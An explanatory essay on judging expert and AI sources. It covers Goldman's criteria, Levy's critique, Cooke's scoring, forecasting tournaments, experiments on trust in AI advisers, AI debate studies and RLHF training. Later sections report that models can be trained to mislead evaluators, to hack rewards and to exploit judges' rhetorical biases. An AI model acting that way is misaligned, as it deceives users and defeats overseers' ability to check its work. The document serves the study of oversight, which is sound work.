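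This example satisfies Goldman's condition, since Chad is about twice as likely to copy Beth when she is right as when she is wrong. So the condition stands, but "dependent" is a poor label for the opinions it excludes. A second person's agreement adds evidence if they did something that would have tended to expose a mistake, such as checking the source.

People can also fail the condition without copying anyone. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, each 90% reliable. Dawn uses one and says the chick is female, while millions of people use the other and say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies a method, the millions of answers together carry no more weight than Dawn's, because any one of them is enough to predict the rest. The same goes for AI models that tend to make mistakes on the same items.

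### Levy's objection

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people already use them. But he argues that novices lack the expertise needed to apply them well enough to settle a serious dispute.

People who deny climate change often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. To answer this objection, a novice has to judge whether the scientists depend on each other too much. Some dependence is healthy. A biologist reasonably relies on the theory of evolution without having tested it, and most scientific papers have several authors who could not do each other's work. The right amount of deference varies between fields and even within them, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field can judge it.

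Other criteria have similar problems. Long-running disputes tend to have people with excellent credentials on both sides. For example, one of the scientists who helped cast doubt on climate research was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Both sides also have incentives, since climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige. Readers need some knowledge of how research works to see why an oil company's money is likely to distort it more than a public grant. Readers who turn to meta-experts, the people who rate experts, still have to decide which meta-experts to trust.

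Levy is sceptical even about track records. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists and epidemiologists disagreed about whether lockdowns had done more good than harm, so there was no agreed result for scoring predictions.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field judges questions in another, and they generally consider those judgements unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides between experts is doing much the same thing with even less knowledge. He says that criteria such as credentials only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a crank institute will trust its experts by the same reasoning that leads others to trust experts at major universities. Telling that person to check credentials won't help, because they have already checked them.

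One defense of judging the source is that Levy asks too much of each criterion. A criterion can provide useful evidence without settling the matter, as long as reliable experts are more likely to meet it than unreliable ones. A referee for Levy's journal pointed out that real experts have long-standing links to earlier generations through training and citation. Levy replies that sophisticated imitators can recruit some people with such links and blame gatekeeping for the shortage of others. But he concedes that imitators may find fewer of them, so the links should still raise the odds of real expertise a little. Levy could answer that a novice doesn't know by how much.

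Levy's examples are also unusually hard disputes that have lasted for years, often because well-funded people worked to keep them going. He says easily understood track records are of little use because disputes they could resolve tend not to persist. This is better read as a point in favour of track records, since it means they resolve disputes quickly where they are available. Many reviewers are also judging a source whose reliability nobody has yet tried to measure, such as a new AI system, rather than choosing between two entrenched camps.

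Levy's objection seems strongest against judging a source by agreement, credentials and interests, which a determined imitator can copy or explain away. It is weaker against a track record if someone neutral chose the questions in advance and nobody disputes the answers. Levy wants institutions to make signs of trustworthiness match reliability, and public scoring would be one way to do that.

### How to score a source

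Roger Cooke's classical model is a method of scoring experts. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and foodborne disease, among other things. The analyst first asks the experts seed questions. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or will before the study ends. Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. An early study found that experienced experts beat inexperienced ones only on questions from their field, and that scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict scores on questions from the field.

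For each question, an expert gives a range, typically chosen to leave a 5% chance that the true value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. With 20 seed questions, about two true values should fall outside the expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would have eight or more misses only about once in 2,400 attempts. Cooke's measure of statistical accuracy is a similar probability, but it also takes into account where the true values fall inside the ranges.

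An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by a measure of informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy is below a threshold get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their combined score. If the analyst sets the threshold well, experts can expect the best long-run score only by stating what they believe.

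The results suggest that reputation is a poor guide to experts' accuracy. Analysts ran 33 professional studies of this kind after 2006, with 320 experts. Analysts usually choose experts for such studies from those nominated by their peers. Of the 320, 227 had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and about a third were below 0.0001. In a few studies the experts also rated one another, and the ratings correlated negatively with performance. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them worked about as well as weighting them equally. These results support Levy's doubts about appraisal by other experts. They also support Goldman's preference for track records, because 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert with acceptable accuracy, and analysts could identify them from the seed questions.

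Weighting experts by their scores gave the best combined forecast in 26 of the 33 studies, and weighting them equally did so in three. That comparison favors score weighting because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. When researchers held some questions back for the test, score weighting still did better than equal weighting, though its accuracy dropped. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who use the classical model, and it concerns estimates of quantities, which are easier to score than a long argument.

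Track records can mislead when the people being judged listen to each other. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands on heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates their beliefs with some random error. In one version, they also consider the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted best so far. All the records are public and accurate. Even so, under plausible conditions this community became less accurate than one whose members relied only on their own tosses, and the scientists whom others listened to most were a worse guide to the truth. Huang attributes this to the community settling too early on the views of a few people. This is only a simulation, but it suggests scoring sources before they confer. Cooke's analysts do keep each expert's answers from the rest of the group.

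Forecasting tournaments now provide similar records for AI systems. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks professional forecasters and AI bots for the probabilities of events that will soon be settled, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post from the team behind that benchmark, reached a similar conclusion.

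Individual forecasters differed widely around these averages. Professionals took the top four places in Wilson's individual ranking, and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, so a reviewer who trusted "AI forecasters" in general would have done much worse than one who looked up which bots had done well. Some of that difference may be hindsight, since a bot can also reach the top ten by luck. A bot's score is direct evidence only about short-term forecasts, and it gives little reason to believe the same system's proof of a theorem.

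### What people do with a track record

A good record is useful only if reviewers respond to it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. For example, they had to say on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily would be half its day-10 size (day 9). The questions were hard enough that participants in the first two experiments got only 49% right, about the same as guessing.

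Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. To establish a track record, the adviser was either always right, right half the time, or never right in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched.

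In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The final question was one they had been very unsure about. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers.

In Experiment 3, a harder test, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a false answer. Instead of a conversation, some students saw only a message stating which answer was correct, without reasons. In Experiment 4, adults recruited online all got feedback, and their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant.

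| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Switched when adviser had always been right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: Bare message | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: Bare message | No | 19% | – | 16% |
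| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people got feedback, they relied much more on an AI adviser that had been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, despite an apparent reversal from 38% to 48%. This is a serious problem for judging the source, because people mostly ask for advice when they don't know the answer, and often they aren't told it later.

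Participants without feedback still had some evidence about the adviser's reliability. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the AI persuaded those who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. So people resisted many of the false answers, but this did not make them more suspicious of the adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

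Feedback did not make people as cautious as it should have. In Experiment 1, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 61% of participants on the final question, even though participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. About 40% would have switched by chance. The researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead participants, but participants thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

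In Experiment 3, participants followed Goldman's advice and trusted an adviser with a perfect record, and 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. That record covered only four questions, and real experts rarely argue for a falsehood on instruction. The result is still worrying, because track records protect reviewers much less against strategic sources than against incompetent ones. A source that wants to deceive on one important question can earn trust by being right about the others, and a longer record would make the deception more effective.

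AI advisers were more persuasive than human ones in Experiment 4. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI had an advantage from the first conversation, before either adviser had a record. This fits a wider pattern in these experiments, in which trust in AI starts high and falls only when people learn of errors. A perfect record significantly helped the AI but not the humans.

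The human advisers were ordinary participants, though, and often knew little about the answers they had to defend. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Bad explanations may have made people less likely to believe them when they were right, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a human expert with a good record. Nobody in any of the experiments earned money for accuracy, and each participant had only five short conversations, so people might be more careful when more is at stake.

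The experiments also measured the truth advantage, which is how much more often an adviser persuades people when its answer is true. On the final question of Experiment 4, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The AI succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment could not establish that the truth advantage was smaller for the AI than for humans. Experiments 1 and 2 found no truth advantage on their final questions, which people were unsure about.

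Jones and colleagues then pooled the AI conversations in which the adviser's record could not have affected the result. They estimate a truth advantage of about one percentage point for people who are 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for people who are 90% confident. Nearly all of it comes from people whose original answer was right, who were harder to persuade the more confident they were. This is of limited help to a reviewer who doesn't know the answer. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

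## The case for letting opposing sides argue before a judge

In the experiments on track records, each participant heard from one adviser, with no one to object when the adviser argued for a falsehood. Researchers call this a consultancy. People who favour debate would add an opponent with a strong reason to object. The reviewer then acts as a judge, hearing both sides and picking a winner. A judge who cannot find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once the opponent points it out.

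Courts have long had opposing sides argue before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way, with the judge's verdict as the reward. The paper points out that people can judge some things they can't do themselves, such as whether a robot has done a backflip. But an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could look for flaws, but it might make some up, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement the judge can assess.

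### Why lying should be harder

In the simplest version, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks as the winner the one that gave more true and useful information. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided after Bob's suggestion might have chosen Bali because they had forgotten about the passport, while one who decided after Alice's objection might have chosen Alaska because they didn't know about the faster service. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change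 the judge's mind.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every statement because the opponent needs to refute only one. If the claim is right, a system's best way to win is to tell the truth, because its opponent can be expected to find any lie.

A debate about prime numbers shows how this could work on a question the judge couldn't answer alone. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice splits it again. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's sums and test whether that number is prime. For primes below a billion, about 30 splits are enough.

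Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y. Alice deserves to win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Each further round of debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question being argued. A judge who only checks a single answer can settle problems whose solutions are quick to verify, a class called NP. With enough rounds of debate, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

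Irving and colleagues describe this only as an analogy. It assumes that both sides argue as well as possible and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Debate also needs some facts that neither side can fake. For example, two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed on heads if nobody shows the coin.

The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" met that condition. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it by revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that couldn't see the image. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, whereas a liar in an ordinary written debate can also make up facts. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time.

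### The same question in a debate and a consultancy

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. One, which the researchers counted as true, was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The other was that the country paid for exploratory research into supersonic airliners and then decided they weren't viable.

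Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. In the first round, Debater 1 said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and that a 1973 American ban kept it off profitable routes across the country. Debater 2 said that the research had never led to a reliable supersonic airliner, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." They wrote their openings simultaneously and could answer each other in the next two rounds.

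A judge who had never heard of Concorde couldn't tell from this who was right, but could see that the dispute depended largely on whether any airline had flown passengers faster than sound. That is much easier to check than the history of American aviation policy. Participants had to decide without looking anything up, so the experiment left out one of the more useful things a debate can do, which is to narrow a dispute to a question the judge can check.

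In a consultancy on the same question, the judge hears from one adviser, who has to defend the statement the researchers assign. The adviser also gets three rounds, and the judge can ask questions between them. An adviser with Statement 2 could tell the same story about failed research. A judge who didn't ask whether supersonic airliners had ever carried passengers might never hear of Concorde. If the judge did ask, the adviser would have to deny it or avoid the question, because the rules forbade it from conceding.

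*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. However, experiments comparing debate with consultancy usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Users of a chatbot that is right more often than that would be better off than these judges, so the results don't show how often people go wrong in everyday use.

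### What the experiments found

Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a story. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the whole story but hid it from the judge, and debate beat consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, repeated this with AI debaters and found that human judges did better than AI ones. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from AI judges in 2024, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see, rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

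In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments in which they hid no text from participants. The experiments involved 507 non-experts and covered ten technical topics, including quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and nuclear fusion, with ten pairs of statements per topic. Roughly half the participants began with a false belief about the topic in general, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants chose a statement, went through one debate or consultancy, and chose again.

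| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58% → 68% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57% → 73% |

The consultant changed more people's minds than the debaters did, but about as many people switched to the wrong answer as to the right one. Those advised by the consultant were also more confident afterward. People who read a debate switched less often, and mostly to the right answer.

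The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it makes debate look more effective than it probably was. The group began below 50%, so guessing again would have raised its score on average. Guessing would also produce a final score of at least 57.6% about 9% of the time, and the gap between the two procedures' final scores could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The changed answers are better evidence. Of the 23 people who changed their answers after a debate, 19 moved towards the truth, compared with about 13 or 14 expected if those 23 had been picked at random.

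Irving and colleagues worried that no argument would move judges away from a falsehood they already believed. Carro and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging. Among people with a false general belief, the share who chose the right statement rose from 20% to 44% after a debate, though most were still wrong.

Judges may be right more often if they can decline to decide. Carro and colleagues pooled these participants with others who had read a debate, and 61% of the combined group had the right answer. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, but only 28% of participants were that confident.

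The materials were also imperfect. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, no subject experts checked them, and a well-informed judge might reasonably have hesitated. Statement 2 is partly true, because the American government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress cancelled it in 1971. The 1973 ban also came three years before Concorde carried paying passengers, so there was hardly an "existing market" to hold back.

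### When an opponent helps an AI judge

A person can't judge every debate used to train an AI system, so developers would like a weaker model to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates didn't generally make models more accurate judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 47.5%, close to chance. Accuracy barely changed for the other proprietary models.

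The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from an honest debater and could still be misled by a dishonest one. That doesn't explain Gemma, which had more to learn. Carro and colleagues suggest that it was too weak to evaluate the arguments.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked more closely at when debate helps. One model, the proposer, solved a problem, a critic said whether the solution was correct and why, and a weaker model judged. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with automatically checkable answers. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Neither condition required a model to defend an assigned answer, so the comparison is fairer than one with a consultant forced to argue for falsehoods.

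Elasky and colleagues scored judges on both correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairs tested and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not provide the same benefit, so the improvement there didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

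The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its claims. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through the program to confirm the failure. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts Elasky and colleagues reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead. So an opponent can also make a judge less careful. The study had only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show which mattered more.

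Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who also read the later rebuttals reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time in the successful pairs. This is a slight problem for the theory, which relies on several rounds of argument to make a hard question simple enough for the judge to decide. However, a judge can often confirm a bug in a program from one good example. Later rounds might matter more for a long proof, where the first objection would itself be hard to assess.

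It is also unclear whether lying is hard because the claim is false or only because the speaker doesn't believe it. An earlier study by the same group, Carro, Mester and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The researchers first established which side each model favoured, then found that models were more persuasive in debates when they argued for that side. But when another AI system compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the model's own view as better written.

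If sincerity gives a debater an advantage, a sincerely mistaken model has it too. Debate would then offer more protection against lies than against honest mistakes. The study can't settle this, because its questions had no agreed right answers.

### Verdicts that depend on rhetoric

Soon after the original proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could accurately judge a debate between debaters more skilled than themselves at persuasion and deception. A judge who responds to style as well as substance will sometimes reward the wrong side, and the opponent's objections may not prevent this.

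In October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues) tested this using detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to include one of four rhetorical devices: repeating an early claim to frame the rest of the case, arguing at greater length, using fallacies such as straw men, or using professional-sounding jargon. They rewrote the true side in some debates and the false side in others. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates.

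Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used a device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half the time would win nearly 59% of the time. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Greater length had the largest estimated effect, but the longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so some judges may have been responding to that reason rather than to the length.

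Liu and colleagues selected debates that were likely to sway a judge. They tried each one on six AI models and kept it only if the device moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away. Otherwise they generated another version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of ordinary jargon or long-windedness. Training that rewards a debater for winning could select for such devices in much the same way, but Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they told their models which devices to use.

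A more serious limitation is that the opponent never got to respond to the device, because the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged. An opponent in a real debate could say that an argument was a straw man, or that a technical term added nothing, and the case for debate relies on such replies. The study shows that judges are vulnerable to these devices when nobody points them out, but not how much of the effect would survive a good rebuttal.

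Some evidence suggests a rebuttal would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But those 88 were a minority, and the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so people may have been more willing to call a side biased if they had already decided against it.

Even without the devices, the judges weren't reliable. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so their overall accuracy was close to 50%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories, two with each order, and never switched the order within a story. The two stories in which the side accusing the culprit spoke second may just have been harder.

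### Better procedures and juries

One simple remedy is to have debaters write their openings simultaneously, as in the supersonic flight debate, so that neither has the advantage of going first or last. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria, which courts have also tried. Before giving a verdict, a judge might have to assess the evidence for each claim, the logic, and the replies to counterarguments. They also suggest directing judges towards certain kinds of evidence. Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Careful readers may be more likely both to notice physical evidence and to solve the case, so telling everyone to look for it might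 raise accuracy by less than this difference.

A more radical proposal is to stop the two sides from competing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AI advisers who disagreed look for the claim that their disagreement depended on. Each could then change its answer. If they agreed, the judge would usually accept the result. On questions where one of them starts with the right answer, the judge's accuracy is roughly

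P(both settle on the true answer) + P(they still disagree and the judge picks the true answer)

In an ordinary debate the two sides never agree, so the outcome depends entirely on the judge, and a judge who can't evaluate the arguments at all can only toss a coin. Suppose instead that the two sides agree on the right answer half the time, agree on the wrong answer 20% of the time, and disagree the other 30%. A judge who accepts their answer when they agree and tosses a coin when they don't will be right 65% of the time.

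In tests with expert-level questions, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with Jiang and colleagues' method, compared with 49.2% with ordinary debate. But the method assumes that the advisers are competent and broadly honest. If they agree on a falsehood, the judge will probably accept it, and a dishonest adviser can pretend to be persuaded or refuse to concede. The method is therefore better suited to detecting honest mistakes than deception.

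Irving and colleagues included the older idea of using several judges in their original proposal. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right 64.8% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 35.2%. Voting therefore helps only if the debate has already made the typical judge better than chance.

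Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people. That beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72, too few to show that weighting helps. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from existing answers, and the members never met. In a separate experiment, people who discussed a debate together did no better after the discussion than before it.

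Discussion can make judges less accurate when they are too similar. Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges and instructed some members to start with a true belief and others with a false one. When all three members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

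Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels made up of copies of the same model got slightly worse. Each judge on the mixed panels also had a different fictional background, so it is unclear whether the models or the backgrounds caused the improvement. Larger panels were not reliably better than smaller ones. The safest interpretation is that a jury should have varied members who vote before any discussion.

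How a jury combines its opinions matters too. If four judges score an answer 2 out of 10 and a fifth, broken or corrupt, gives it 10, the average nearly doubles to 3.6, while the median, or middle score, stays at 2. *RoPoLL*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves more generally that one corrupted judge on a panel of AI judges can distort a simple average without limit, while a more robust way of combining scores can tolerate up to half the jury being corrupted.

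A robust average, such as the median, doesn't help if most of the jury shares the same weakness. If four out of five judges mistake jargon for expertise, the median judge does too, and adding more judges like them makes the wrong verdict more likely. Winning by exploiting judges' systematic errors is called judge hacking. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that diverse juries could reduce it because their members are less likely to make the same mistakes.

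## The case that persuasion can outrun review

A weakness shared by a whole panel of reviewers does little harm until someone learns to exploit it. Pessimists about review expect AI systems to learn to exploit such weaknesses, because developers train them on reviewers' verdicts, which gives them constant practice at winning approval. They also argue that a long argument can contain a false step that nobody can find, not even an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong. If they are right, then for some conclusions, approval from even the most careful reviewer is very weak evidence of truth.

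### Training for approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's answers. Having them rate every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The first model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge provides the scores. With either method, the truth of an answer affects training only as far as the human or AI judge can recognise it.

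A simple calculation shows how training on a judge's approval can favor persuasive errors over correct answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 75% are obviously wrong, and 5% are wrong but persuasive. The judge approves 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones, and 95% of the persuasive errors. Each round of training then scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate.

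| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Persuasive errors | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 28% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 81% |
| 10 | 42% | 58% | 89% |
| 20 | 11% | 89% | 93% |

Training works well at first, because it mostly removes obviously wrong answers. After that, the remaining answers are either correct or persuasive but wrong, and the judge slightly prefers the wrong ones. Approval keeps rising while accuracy falls sharply, so a developer who sees only the approval rate will think that training is going well. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better.

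The collapse happens only because the judge approves persuasive errors more often than correct answers. If the judge approved 75% of the persuasive errors instead of 95%, correct answers would eventually replace them. So the pessimists are claiming that every judge prefers some false answers to true ones, and that enough training will produce those false answers.

### An early demonstration and its flaws

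In 2024 there was little evidence that ordinary RLHF made models mislead real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether it did, using two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

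For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

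They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and 10 students to judge the programs. The first group had the story in front of them but only three minutes to decide. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | False acceptances |
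|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after, so they measure how well it defended wrong answers each time.

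Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Training also made the programs harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the program from before training. But it passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the earlier program failed the first test an evaluator tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a drop in effort does not explain their mistakes.

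Later work casts serious doubt on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the reward models were never given the stories and scored each argument using only the question and the two options. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

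When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave the whole story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The original result therefore seems fragile. In the programming task, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

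Wen replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't been shown the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument. Chandna and colleagues' own evidence is incomplete, because they corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

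Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but they may be a better guide to what happens when the judge cannot check an answer at all. A reward model without access to the story can score an argument only on how it sounds, and pessimists expect reviewers of very advanced AI systems to be in much the same position.

### Adding a critic to the training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) is a stronger test of both the problem and a possible remedy. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge, as a future AI system might overtake its supervisor. The researchers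 knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

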